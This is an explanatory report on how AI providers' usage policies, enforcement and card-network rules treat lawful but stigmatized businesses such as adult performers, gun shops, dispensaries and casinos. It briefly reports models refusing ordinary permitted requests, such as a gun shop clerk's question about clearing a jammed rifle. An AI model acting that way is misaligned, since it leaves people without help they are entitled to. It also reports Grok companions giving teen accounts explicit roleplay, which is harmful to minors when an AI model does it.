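# Should General-Purpose AI Providers Serve Lawful but Stigmatized Industries?

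## Background: stigmatized industries and the points at which an AI provider can refuse

A general-purpose AI provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, offers a model usable for almost any task through an app, a developer interface or downloadable weights. The same model can draft a school newsletter, describe a rifle for a shop's website, answer a gambler's question about a late withdrawal or write a sexual message to a paying subscriber. Providers set limits in a usage policy, the part of their terms that lists prohibited and restricted uses. Some of these limits affect lawful businesses that much of the public disapproves of, such as sellers of pornography, guns, cannabis or bets in places where those sales are legal. Banks and card companies have turned such sellers away for decades, and AI providers now face the same choice.

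Four hypothetical businesses show how much the cases differ. Each does some work that any shop or office would do, and some that is specific to the trade people object to.

| Business | Legal footing | An ordinary task for a model | A task at the core of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adult performer, self-employed, who sells videos and messages to subscribers | Usually no special license; obscenity and age laws apply | Planning a month of filming dates | Writing explicit captions and messages |
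| Licensed firearms retailer | A US federal license, plus whatever the state requires | Answering questions about opening hours | Helping a buyer choose a pistol |
| State-licensed cannabis dispensary that sells to adults for recreation | A state license, for sales that federal law forbids | Drawing up the staff rota | Describing products and their effects on a menu |
| Licensed online casino | A license from the gambling regulator where it takes bets | Translating a help page | Running a chatbot that accepts wagers |

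### What a provider sells, and who signs with whom

The most familiar product is the chat app, where a person opens an account, types a request and reads the answer. Companies can also buy the app for their staff. A developer interface, or API, lets a company's own software send text or images to the model and receive its answers, so the company can build a product around the model. The casino's chatbot would normally work this way. OpenAI also displays merchants' goods and sells advertising inside ChatGPT, so a shop may want a place in the app without using the model for its own work.

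An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can be downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented computers. The license may forbid certain uses, but the model's maker does not see the requests and cannot switch the copy off.

Each hosted product has its own terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain separate provisions for the API, the business versions of ChatGPT, customized chatbots (GPTs), and business listings. People who build apps for ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, and advertisers accept its *Advertising Terms*. A firearms retailer that wants both a chatbot on its website and an advertisement in ChatGPT is therefore applying twice under different rules, and can be accepted for one and refused for the other.

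An AI provider contracts with a business customer, the company or self-employed person who uses the model in their work or builds products on it. If the customer builds a product, the customer deals with the end users, the people who use that product. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may use the model to power products for its own users, and Anthropic may suspend the customer's access if any of those users breaks the usage policy. Under xAI's business terms, this arrangement creates no direct contract between xAI and the end users. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement made the customer responsible for everything that end users do through the customer's application. So if a gambler gets a casino's chatbot to produce something forbidden, the provider's remedy is against the casino. A business in a stigmatized industry therefore has to police its own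 customers to keep its access to the model.

A provider can also drop a customer without accusing it of anything. Anthropic's commercial terms let either side end the contract "for convenience", but only Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was more restrictive, letting the company end a contract early for an uncured breach, the closure or insolvency of the customer's business, or an intellectual-property claim it could not otherwise resolve. But OpenAI reserves the right to remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. Such a clause matters a good deal to the performer or the gun shop, because it lets a provider refuse them on grounds that appear in no published list of prohibited uses.

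### Three levels of refusal

A customer-level refusal turns away an account or a listing because of the customer's line of business. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), advertisers whose primary business falls within a restricted or prohibited category, such as weapons, may be ineligible to advertise at all. A firearms retailer could therefore be refused even if it wanted to advertise only hiking boots. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), which govern shopping, apply to products instead. They exclude adult subscriptions, firearms, cannabis and online casinos, which covers the main products of all four businesses. A shop that sells only cannabis would have nothing it could list.

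In a use-level refusal, the provider accepts the customer but prohibits certain uses of the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists real-money gambling as a prohibited use. On a plain reading, a casino may use the model to translate its help page but not to take bets.

An output-level refusal occurs when the model or a filter declines to produce a text, image or action. For example, an adult performer asks for an explicit caption and the model replies that it can't help. These refusals do not always match the written rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes real-time safeguards that may block some outputs, and adds that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A gun shop clerk who asks how to clear a jammed rifle might be refused even though no rule forbids the question, and might get a better answer after rewording it.

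The levels of refusal leave a business with different options. The retailer that loses its advertising account because it sells guns can get the account back only if it stops selling them. The casino that loses the betting chatbot can still use the provider's services for everything else. The clerk who gets a blocked answer can try again, but the shop can't plan around these refusals because nobody has told it in advance which questions will fail.

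The points at which a provider can refuse also overlap. Anthropic states that its rules do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", wording that dates from an update effective 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The same policy forbids sexually explicit content, so an adult performer can be a customer but can't use the model to make the explicit content she sells. A dispensary, which mostly needs product descriptions and a staff rota, can use the model for much more of its work. How much a use-level rule restricts a business depends on how much of that business consists of the forbidden use, and for adult creators that share is unusually high.

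### What makes an industry stigmatized

The modern study of stigma starts with the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 defined it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and that turns a whole person into a "tainted, discounted one" (quoted in *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*). Management scholars later applied Goffman's idea to organizations, and Hudson (2008), in *Against all odds*, drew the distinction that most of them now use, between event-stigma and core-stigma. Event-stigma results from something an organization did, and the organization can recover from it. For example, a carmaker that cheats on emissions tests can pay the fine, replace its managers and sell cars again. Core-stigma attaches to an organization's central purpose. An apology won't help a casino with someone who thinks taking bets is wrong, because the casino can't stop taking bets and remain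 a casino.

Hudson calls core-stigma nonrecoverable, which seems right for a single firm but too strong for a whole industry over decades. In *Eliciting Acceptance for 'Illicit' Organizations* (2014), Helms and Patterson studied mixed martial arts organizations, which were stigmatized but increasingly accepted, and argued that the stigma itself may have helped them gain acceptance. A provider's judgment that an industry belongs on its prohibited list can therefore become outdated.

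The judgment also depends on who is making it. Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025), in *Organizational Stigma*, describe stigma as "in the eye of the beholder", the product of differing audiences. A gun shop can be an ordinary, well-liked business in one county and an embarrassment in the next. An AI provider answers to several audiences, including its staff, investors, large corporate clients and legislators, and there's no reason to expect them to agree about guns.

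A supplier has reason to care what people think of its customer, because stigma can spread from a business to the parties it deals with, including customers, suppliers and regulators. Hudson and Okhuysen gave this standard explanation in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole* (2009), a study of men's bathhouses based on observation, archives and interviews. The bathhouses worked to shield their partners, with tactics that varied with the hostility of the surroundings. An AI provider is a supplier in this sense. Being shunned is hardest on small firms, and an independent performer is about as small as a business can be. *Constraints and Opportunities of Stigma* (2022), a study of entrepreneurs in the sex industry, points out that new and small businesses already run a higher risk of failure before any stigma is added. It also notes that some of these entrepreneurs do well despite the stigma.

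Economists have studied the same subject by looking at transactions. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, Roth (2007) calls a transaction repugnant when a buyer and a seller are willing but third parties think it should not take place. One of his examples is horsemeat, which California restaurants cannot serve because 60 percent of voters, more than 4.6 million people, outlawed its sale for human consumption in a 1998 referendum. The law was not about food safety, and it did not make it illegal to kill horses. These voters did not want to eat horse and did not want anyone else to eat it either. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), in its account of Roth's 2026 book *Moral Economics*, adds that the objections are moral or religious and that he distinguishes repugnance from disgust.

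Roth's purest case is dwarf tossing, in which people pay to throw a person with dwarfism, often in a bar. Several French towns banned it in the 1990s. A man who made his living by being thrown challenged a ban in court and then before the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. He lost on grounds of public order and human dignity. In disputes about pornography, too, the person whose dignity the rule is supposed to protect often wants the work.

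Payment tends to increase repugnance. Roth observes that people approve of loans, adoption and love when they are given freely but object when they have a price, and he suggests that prostitution may belong in this group. He sorts the worries about payment into three kinds: that it turns people into objects, that it pressures the poor into things they would otherwise refuse, and that tolerating one sale leads to worse ones. All three appear in arguments about adult content. Roth also stresses that repugnance is hard to predict. Charging interest was once widely repugnant, and life insurance had to overcome the feeling that it was a bet on someone's death.

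Roth's table of transactions that are or once were repugnant includes pornography, prostitution, gambling and marijuana, but not firearms. I think Roth had reason to leave firearms out, because most people who object to gun shops are worried about whoever might get shot, and a shooting victim is not a party to the sale.

Gun shops fit Hudson's account better because a sizable audience condemns them for what they exist to do. The two accounts also suit different levels of refusal. Hudson's stigma attaches to the organization, so a provider that shares or fears it will refuse the customer. A provider that shares Roth's repugnance, which is about a kind of sale, could accept the customer and refuse the use.

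A stigmatized industry is one that is lawful where it operates but that much of the public regards as morally tainted.

### What stigma is not

Providers, banks and legislators often give reasons other than stigma for refusing the same businesses. Some of those reasons are good, and it helps to consider them separately from stigma.

Illegality is, in principle, the easiest to separate from stigma. Many illegal acts, such as driving slightly over the speed limit, carry little stigma, and the performer's work is heavily stigmatized even though it is legal. The dispensary is the borderline case because it is lawful under one government with jurisdiction over it and unlawful under another.

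Stigma is harder to separate from harm. Publishers Weekly's review of Roth's *Moral Economics* describes repugnant transactions as ones that do no easily measurable harm to the people who want to ban them, but Roth concedes that the motives for bans are usually mixed. Limits on pornography reflect revulsion at commercial sex, but also worries about neighborhoods and about whether everyone involved is willing. With gambling and drugs, addiction raises the question of whether the buyer is choosing freely in the sense economists normally mean. Tobacco involves both stigma and harm. *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, a study of media coverage of the US tobacco industry from 1980 to 2016, traces three phases of growing stigma. The first, up to 1992, was a fight about establishing harm, so the moral taint followed from evidence about health. Someone who refuses to serve a cigarette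 maker may be reacting to the stigma or to the harm, and probably can't say which.

A bank holds a business's money and makes payments from its account. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules for card payments, and a payment processor handles those payments for sellers. When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the seller may have to return the money, which is called a chargeback. A company can refuse a product because of this risk rather than moral disapproval. OpenAI, for example, excludes cruise tickets, timeshares and charter flights from its shopping feature because of high chargeback risk. The motive is harder to identify when a company refuses adult subscriptions. A subscriber whose spouse finds the charge on a statement has a reason to deny having made it, so shame about the product can itself cause disputes. One way to tell the motives apart is to check whether the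 refusal depends on the individual seller's record. A company worried about chargebacks should be willing to serve a performer who has almost none.

US civil rights law forbids hotels and restaurants to turn people away because of protected characteristics such as race or religion, but it offers no such protection to gun dealers or pornographers. The usual explanation is that people choose their trade and not their race, but this does not explain why the law also protects religion, which people can change. The bathhouses in Hudson and Okhuysen's study are a hard case because their customers are largely gay men, and a supplier that says it objects to the business may be objecting to the customers. Anthropic forbids users of its products to discriminate on the basis of sexual orientation, among other attributes, but that rule covers what customers do with the model and does not determine whom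 Anthropic must accept as a customer.

### Lawful where?

Whether a business is lawful depends on the jurisdiction. A dispensary in Denver can sell recreational cannabis under a Colorado license, but those sales remain an offense under the federal Controlled Substances Act. In Kansas, the same sales would break state law too. Similarly, a casino's license to take bets in New Jersey gives it no right to take them in Utah.

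The law on sex work varies even more. Nevada allows licensed brothels in some counties, though not in Las Vegas. New Zealand decriminalized sex work in 2003 and regulates it largely as work. Most US states criminalize both buying and selling sex. The same brothel booking assistant could therefore be routine software in Auckland and evidence of a crime in Texas.

A provider that serves customers in many countries must decide whose law to follow. It can follow the law where each customer operates, which means checking licenses and locations, or it can apply the strictest rule everywhere, which takes less work but shuts out people who are doing nothing illegal. Anthropic's policy combines the two approaches. Its ban on selling controlled substances or weapons applies only to illegal sales, which leaves room for licensed sellers. Its ban on facilitating prostitution has no such qualifier, even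 though it appears under a heading about breaking the law, so read literally it covers even a licensed brothel in Nevada.

### Whether a provider may refuse, and whether it should

People who argue about these cases often confuse whether a provider may refuse the performer or the gun shop with whether it should. Whether it may refuse depends on what its terms allow, what anti-discrimination statutes cover, and whether a legislature can oblige a private company to serve. Whether it should refuse depends on how much serving the customer would burden the provider, what harm the use would do, and what the refused business would lose. A provider can treat a customer unfairly while acting within its rights, and it can also have a sound reason to refuse someone whom the law requires it to serve.

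## What the AI providers' rules refuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid sexual content involving minors and intimate images of people who did not consent. They agree much less about the lawful work of the four businesses. Anthropic forbids writing explicit captions for a performer but has no rule against running a betting chatbot for a licensed casino. OpenAI forbids the chatbot. It has no general rule against the captions, but it tells its models to decline most requests to write them.

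### Sexual content for adults

Anthropic's ban is the broadest. Its usage policy prohibits depicting or requesting sex acts, any content "related to sexual fetishes or fantasies", and erotic chat. It makes no exception for fiction, for verified adults or for a performer writing about herself. Read literally, the fantasies clause would also ban a chapter of a romance novel or a magazine's advice column. The policy applies to everyone who uses Claude, Anthropic's model, including through a cloud company or another firm's product, so a performer can't avoid the ban by subscribing to a caption-writing service that runs on Claude.

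Another Anthropic rule affects her even though it has nothing to do with sex. Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI, and nobody may use Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human. A bank's help desk can comply by adding one line at the top of the chat window. But the performer's subscribers are paying for her attention, and a notice that she isn't there would remove much of its value to them. She could still ask Claude to draft a friendly, non-explicit reply and send it herself, because a person would then be answering the messages.

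OpenAI deals with sexual content in two documents. One, its usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual material, but contains no general ban on sexual content for consenting adults. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a summary of the latest revision, lists no change on adult content, gambling or weapons. If the usage policy were the only rule, the performer could use ChatGPT to write her captions.

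The second document is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), tells OpenAI's models not to write erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts "where sensitive content is appropriate". A caption advertising a performer's video probably wouldn't qualify as artistic, because even a short story doesn't seem to in one of OpenAI's examples. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer keeps the sexual tension but leaves out the explicit detail. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of both revisions in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) deal largely with teenagers and mention no change on erotica.

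A company that builds a caption-writing app on OpenAI's API can't switch off the erotica rule. OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive by authority, and this rule is at the "system" level, above anything a developer writes. If a developer tells the model that every user is a verified adult, the model should still decline.

One exception to the rule helps the performer. OpenAI tells its models to translate, summarize, paraphrase or correct sensitive text that the user supplies, even if they should not write it from scratch. The company reasons that translating text the user already has adds very little risk. So if the performer writes her captions in Spanish, she can get them in English with the grammar corrected, as long as the model adds nothing explicit. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited even in translation.

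Google's rule depends on purpose. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars sexually explicit content, such as content "created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A novelist has a fair chance of qualifying, but the performer has almost none because she writes her captions for the purpose Google names. Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, the company's chatbot should not produce pornography or erotic content either, though Google adds that context matters.

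xAI, which makes the Grok models, now publishes its rules under another name. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and using people's likenesses in pornography. The current text carries the date 14 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). Both prohibitions appear as examples of violating someone's privacy or right to publicity, which is a person's control over the commercial use of their own image. A performer who edits her own photographs violates nobody's privacy, but the examples include no exception for consent, so it isn't clear whether she may do it.

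### Guns, bets and cannabis

Anthropic has different rules for making weapons and selling them. It prohibits using Claude to design, produce, modify or test a weapon, even when the work is legal. It prohibits using Claude for weapons sales only when the sales are illegal, so a firearms retailer may use Claude to describe a rifle or compare two pistols for a customer. A gunsmith at the same shop may not use Claude to help fit a new barrel to that rifle, because that would be modifying a weapon.

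OpenAI forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", the same wording as in its October 2025 policy. The ban is not limited to illegal weapons or illegal sales, and helping a buyer choose a pistol is help with procurement in the ordinary sense of the word. Taken literally, "use" would even cover a hunting-safety course. OpenAI may have had armed groups in mind, since the line comes directly after the one on terrorism, but retailers who rely on that guess risk losing their accounts.

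The Model Spec is more permissive than the usage policy. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users mean well when a request is ambiguous. In one example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter because the user has shown no intention of building it. A model that follows this guidance could answer a gun buyer's question even if the usage policy, read literally, bars the gun shop from submitting that question to the model.

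OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling has no exception for licensed operators, so it clearly covers the casino's betting chatbot. It is less clear whether the ban covers related work, such as writing an email that offers new players a bonus or reading chat logs to flag players who show signs of addiction. The ban could apply to anything that supports real-money gambling, or only to placing and taking bets. The narrower reading seems more sensible to me, because the broader one would stop a casino from using the model to protect its customers.

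Anthropic has no gambling rule, so its general rules apply to a licensed casino. Customers may not use Claude in products that employ manipulative techniques "to distort behavior by impairing decision-making" or that exploit people because of their economic situation. Both rules probably forbid a system that detects when someone has just lost the rent money and sends a personal message urging another bet, but neither obviously forbids a chatbot that takes bets when gamblers ask.

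For cannabis, neither Anthropic's ban on illegal drug sales nor OpenAI's ban on "illicit" goods specifies whether state or federal law decides. Anthropic also forbids breaking the law "in your jurisdiction", but a dispensary is in both a state and a federal jurisdiction. It can use either company's models for nearly all of its work if state law decides, but if federal law does, even its bookkeeping assists an illegal sale. Google's rule is also unclear. It forbids facilitating illegal activity, but its example is instructions for obtaining "illegal or regulated" substances, goods or services, and regulated goods include handguns, which licensed shops mostly sell legally.

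A dispensary can use Claude to explain in general terms what a product contains and does. If its chatbot recommends a product and a dose for a particular customer's back pain, Anthropic requires the dispensary to have a qualified person review the recommendation first and to tell the customer that AI produced it. OpenAI similarly forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

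### Twelve tasks under two usage policies

In the table, "allowed" means that the company's rules contain nothing against the task. Either company could still decline to keep the customer.

| Business | Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult performer | Bookkeeping | Allowed | Allowed |
| | Non-explicit promotional post | Open: how far does "related to" fantasies reach? | Allowed |
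| | Explicit captions | Prohibited | No rule against the use, but the model should usually decline to write them |
| Firearms retailer | Bookkeeping | Allowed | Allowed |
| | Product page for a hunting rifle | Allowed if the sale is legal | Open: may count as "procurement" |
| | Chatbot that helps a buyer choose a pistol | Allowed if the sale is legal | Prohibited on a literal reading |
| Cannabis dispensary | Bookkeeping | Open: state or federal law? | Open: state or federal law? |
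| | Email about a holiday sale | Open, for the same reason | Open, for the same reason |
| | Menu describing products and effects | Open, for the same reason | Open, for the same reason |
| Online casino | Bookkeeping | Allowed | Allowed |
| | Email offering a bonus to new players | Allowed where licensed, if not manipulative | Open: "gambling" has no definition |
| | Chatbot that accepts wagers | Allowed where licensed | Prohibited |

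Both companies' rules allow ordinary office work for stigmatized industries other than cannabis. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify starting such a business. So OpenAI does not want its model to withhold help because a trade has a bad name, at least with business plans.

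The performer and the casino would choose different providers. Anthropic refuses the task at the center of the performer's work but allows the casino's, subject to the law. OpenAI refuses the casino's betting chatbot, though it will at least translate and correct the performer's explicit text. Both companies presumably know about the same harms from gambling and pornography, so safety can't be the whole explanation for this difference. They have either weighed those harms differently or given weight to something else.

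### Stricter rules for listings and advertisements

OpenAI is stricter about what it displays than about what its models help to make. Its commerce policies bar the four businesses' main products from ChatGPT's shopping feature, along with alcohol, cigarettes, vapes, nicotine pouches, sex toys and pepper spray. A wine merchant can use ChatGPT to write tasting notes for a bottle but can't list the bottle in the shopping feature.

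OpenAI lists some exclusions under the heading "Payment-network restricted businesses and products", including debt relief, check cashing, cryptocurrency sales, bail bonds and paid identity-theft monitoring. It explains that payment networks and financial partners commonly restrict them. A bail bond agent who can't get a listing is therefore affected by a judgment that the payment industry made and OpenAI adopted. OpenAI presents this group as an addition to its other categories. It lists adult subscriptions, firearms and online casinos under separate headings, mostly without giving reasons. Card companies may have influenced those exclusions too, but readers can't tell from the policy.

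In advertising, OpenAI currently rejects adult content, alcohol, tobacco, gambling and recreational cannabis. The adult category is wide enough to include dating apps and sexual health products. Some exceptions depend on what the advertisement is for:

- A casino resort may be able to advertise a hotel stay.
- A cannabis-related business may be able to advertise a CBD cream, made from a non-intoxicating compound in hemp, if it contains no THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis.
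- A clothing shop may be able to advertise lingerie in an ordinary retail setting.

None of this helps an online casino, because it has no rooms to rent out. OpenAI also reviews the page an advertisement links to, so it would reject a food-delivery company's advertisement that links to a page selling beer.

OpenAI's advertising list also excludes individual job openings, apartment rentals and public service announcements from governments, so being on the list does not necessarily mean that OpenAI disapproves of something. OpenAI describes the present categories as an early phase and expects to add more. For the regulated and sensitive categories, it gives user trust and brand safety as its reasons. It also withholds advertisements from conversations about weapons, gambling or sex, which keeps other advertisers from appearing next to those subjects. Even if OpenAI accepted a shop selling gun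 safes as an advertiser, the shop could not reach people while they were asking ChatGPT about guns.

### Enforcement and exceptions

Most enforcement starts with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (which sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files). Users can also report violations, and staff may review what the systems flag. OpenAI can warn the customer, limit the account or close it, and it considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record. The customer can appeal by email, but OpenAI says only that it "may" notify the customer of its reasons, so a business could have to appeal without knowing what it did wrong.

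Google also combines automated systems with human review and allows appeals. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, not just the AI products. A performer who keeps her email, calendar and contracts in her Google account would risk all of them if she repeatedly used Google's AI to write captions that broke the policy. The page's examples of what Google looks for include fraud, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, but not consensual pornography. That omission may indicate Google's priorities, but it doesn't give her permission.

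Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. Under the June 2024 policy, these penalties applied if Anthropic learned that a customer had violated the rules, but under the current policy Anthropic need only suspect that the customer "may have" done so. This matters to a business whose ordinary vocabulary resembles that of a violation. A gun shop's stock list contains many of the same words as a request from someone planning a shooting, and a classifier doesn't have access to the shop's federal license.

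Both companies can make exceptions for particular customers. Customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic may also write different use restrictions into contracts with government customers. OpenAI may exempt a specific partner when an otherwise prohibited use is "beneficial to society" and has suitable safeguards, and it gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. A licensed casino could ask OpenAI for an exemption, but it would have to persuade the company that its gambling business benefits society.

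Neither company names a program for adult creators. Existing programs show that a provider can check who a customer is and loosen its safeguards accordingly. Checking that a performer is an adult and that the pictures are of her is arguably easier than checking that a security researcher means well. If Anthropic doesn't offer her such a program, it is probably because it doesn't want to serve that use, not because it can't verify her.

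### What the models decline in practice

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they behave when a business uses them. In a thread on the company's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, a user reported that ChatGPT had claimed it would never allow explicit content, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just announced erotica for adults. A chatbot's claim is poor evidence of its maker's plans, but the complaint shows how confusing it can be for a customer when the usage policy, the company's announcements and the model's answers conflict.

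Models can also produce content that a reasonable rule would prohibit. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, assessed Grok in January 2026 and found that its companion characters engaged in explicit erotic roleplay. Even the companions built for teenagers became less safe in long conversations and eventually gave teen accounts explicit content in the voices of the adult companions. One company's output filter can thus let explicit content reach a minor while another company's stricter filter refuses requests from a performer who is plainly an adult.

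Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy gives refusal rates for the routine requests of lawful businesses, and individual complaints aren't enough to calculate them. A fair test would send each model several wordings of each of the twelve tasks in the table, then compare the refusal rates with those for the same kinds of request from a shoe shop. If a model refused to write a gun shop's holiday hours more often than the shoe shop's, the trade would have to be the cause, because the task is identical.

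### From banned trades to banned uses

An early version of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) named whole lines of business. Its section on "illegal or highly regulated goods or services" put lawful but closely supervised trades under the same heading as crimes. It barred customers from using Claude to bet on sports or to design, market or help distribute weapons. Under that version, a licensed gun shop could not have used Claude to write a product page.

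By June 2024, Anthropic had removed the line on sports betting from its policy. The policy still forbade marketing weapons, promoting payday loans, and taking part in multi-level marketing, in which sellers earn money partly by recruiting other sellers. The current policy doesn't name payday loans or multi-level marketing. It instead forbids exploitative practices such as "predatory lending" and pyramid schemes, and it forbids selling weapons only where the sale is illegal.

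Anthropic made a similar change to its rules on politics in August 2025. It said its blanket restrictions had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, and that it would now restrict deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. In the November 2026 sentence about not prohibiting any industry, Anthropic stated as a general principle what it had already been doing one industry at a time.

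This approach is fairer to careful businesses, but it makes it harder to predict what the rules allow. A payday lender in 2024 knew that it could not use Claude to promote its loans. Today it has to judge whether Anthropic would consider those loans predatory, and it may learn the answer only after it has built its software. A lender with moderate rates is still better off, since it can now argue that its loans are not predatory.

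The change did not extend to sexual content, where the four prohibitions in Anthropic's section on sexually explicit material are almost word for word the same in June 2024 and November 2026. The rules now distinguish lawful gun sales from unlawful ones and fair loans from predatory ones, but they make no exception for a performer who can show that everyone involved is a consenting adult.

xAI moved from permissive rules toward stricter ones. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* describes the "spicy" mode that xAI added to its image and video generator in July 2025, which removed protections regarding adult content. People used the tools to make sexually suggestive images of young women and girls. In January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported, the company disabled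 sexualized images of real people after widespread criticism. That restriction addressed the harm to the people in the pictures and was narrower than a ban on sexual content as such.

OpenAI at first controlled its customers much more closely. According to the changelog in its usage policy, in February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. Until November 2022, developers also had to register their applications. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, so a business could start without registering but might lose access later.

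OpenAI's position on erotica has changed several times. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, instructed the assistant not to serve content unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI relaxed this rule in February 2025, allowing written erotica in appropriate contexts as part of a move away from "AI paternalism". In October, OpenAI announced erotica for adults. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company was retreating from adult content to concentrate on business tools. An adult performer who waited for the new mode is left with roughly the February 2025 rule, so the model will write her captions only if it classifies her work as an appropriate context.

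## How card networks and payment firms exclude lawful sellers

An adult performer who sells videos through a subscription site has no contract with Mastercard, but Mastercard's rules affect which videos she can sell. The rules reach her through a bank, a payment processor and the site, each of which may add its own restrictions. When the site rejects a video, she often can't tell whose rule she broke.

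### From the network to the seller

Card networks carry payment messages between banks and usually reach sellers through acquirers, the banks that accept card payments on a seller's behalf and pass on the money. Payment processors such as Stripe often sign up the sellers. The merchant is whoever the cardholder pays. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organization, points out in its *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) that on a site like OnlyFans the merchant is the site. A performer there is the merchant's supplier, so she is one step further from the network than a gun shop with its own card reader.

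In its rules dated 3 June, Mastercard (2025) holds the acquirer responsible for its merchants. The acquirer must monitor them continually and answer to Mastercard if they break a rule. If one shop in a chain breaks a rule, the acquirer must ensure that all the others comply. An acquirer can ask Mastercard to review a penalty, but the rule offers no such review to the merchant.

Each merchant also has a four-digit merchant category code, which normally reflects its main business, but any transaction that includes a bet must carry a gambling code. A casino hotel, for example, can charge for a room under a hotel code but must use a gambling code for a bet. A bank that issues cards can use these codes to block every gambling payment without knowing anything about the individual casino.

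Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 prohibits two kinds of sale. The first is any sale that breaks a law applying to the merchant, the cardholder, either bank or Mastercard itself. This appears to exclude US cannabis dispensaries, since federal law applies to all of these parties. The second is any sale that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage Mastercard's goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. Most of the rule's examples are sexual, such as images of nonconsensual sex, the exploitation of minors and bestiality. The examples don't include guns or licensed gambling, but the wording would let Mastercard object to those sales too.

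Mastercard can charge an acquirer $200,000 for each merchant that submits forbidden transactions. If the acquirer can prove that the practice began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, it may pay $2,500 a day instead, so it pays less if it catches the problem early. An acquirer that ignores a notice, or receives several, may also have to pay for an audit of its business. Mastercard can also put the merchant on MATCH Pro, a shared database that acquirers check before they accept a new merchant. A merchant on that list will struggle to find another acquirer.

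### Why companies refuse more than the rules require

A processor earns very little from a small seller compared with what one penalty could cost. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, a September 2023 investigation, gives Stripe's standard fee as 2.9 percent of each payment plus 30 cents. At that rate, a processor would collect $220 a month from a performer with 250 subscribers paying $20 each per month. Covering one $200,000 penalty would take almost 76 years of those fees, and even longer in practice because the processor has to pass part of them to banks and the network. A contract can require the seller to reimburse the processor, but a self-employed performer is unlikely to have $200,000.

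The processor could reduce this risk by examining each seller, but that would also cost money, while refusing the whole category costs almost nothing. At the time of 404 Media's investigation, Stripe refused pornography, including explicit literature, as well as strip clubs and online dating services. Mastercard's rules don't require such a broad ban, and some other processors take Mastercard payments for adult sites. But few do, and according to the ACLU, those that do often charge more. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, told 404 Media that Stripe's refusal sends performers to "a financial red light district".

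The rules are also vague, and the risk of a fine discourages companies from testing their limits. *Adult Content Prohibitions* (Walters Law Group, 2022), by a law firm that advises the adult industry, traces many payment firms' bans to US obscenity law. A 2001 guide for producers, known as the Cambria List, listed subjects that prosecutors tended to pursue, including "black men / white women themes" and "transsexuals". Federal obscenity prosecutions had almost disappeared by 2022, yet banks and processors still banned much of the material that had once attracted them. Some companies allowed bondage, while others banned it. The law firm adds that sites may impose their own limits to protect their reputations, even when no bank or processor has asked them to.

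A performer who wants to sell a bondage video has to satisfy the most cautious company between her and the card network. If the acquirer would accept the video but the site wouldn't, she can't appeal to the acquirer, because she is not its customer.

### Pornhub and the 2021 standards

The networks' strongest reason for intervening is abuse material. In December 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof published "The Children of Pornhub", which told the story of Serena Fleites. *Court* (McGrady, 2026), an article for the adult-industry news site AVN, reports that Fleites says she was victimized in her early teens. Within days of the column, Mastercard said it had confirmed unlawful content on Pornhub, and Mastercard and Visa cut the site off. Pornhub then removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. The cutoff also ended card sales on the site for performers who had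 verified their identities and uploaded only their own work.

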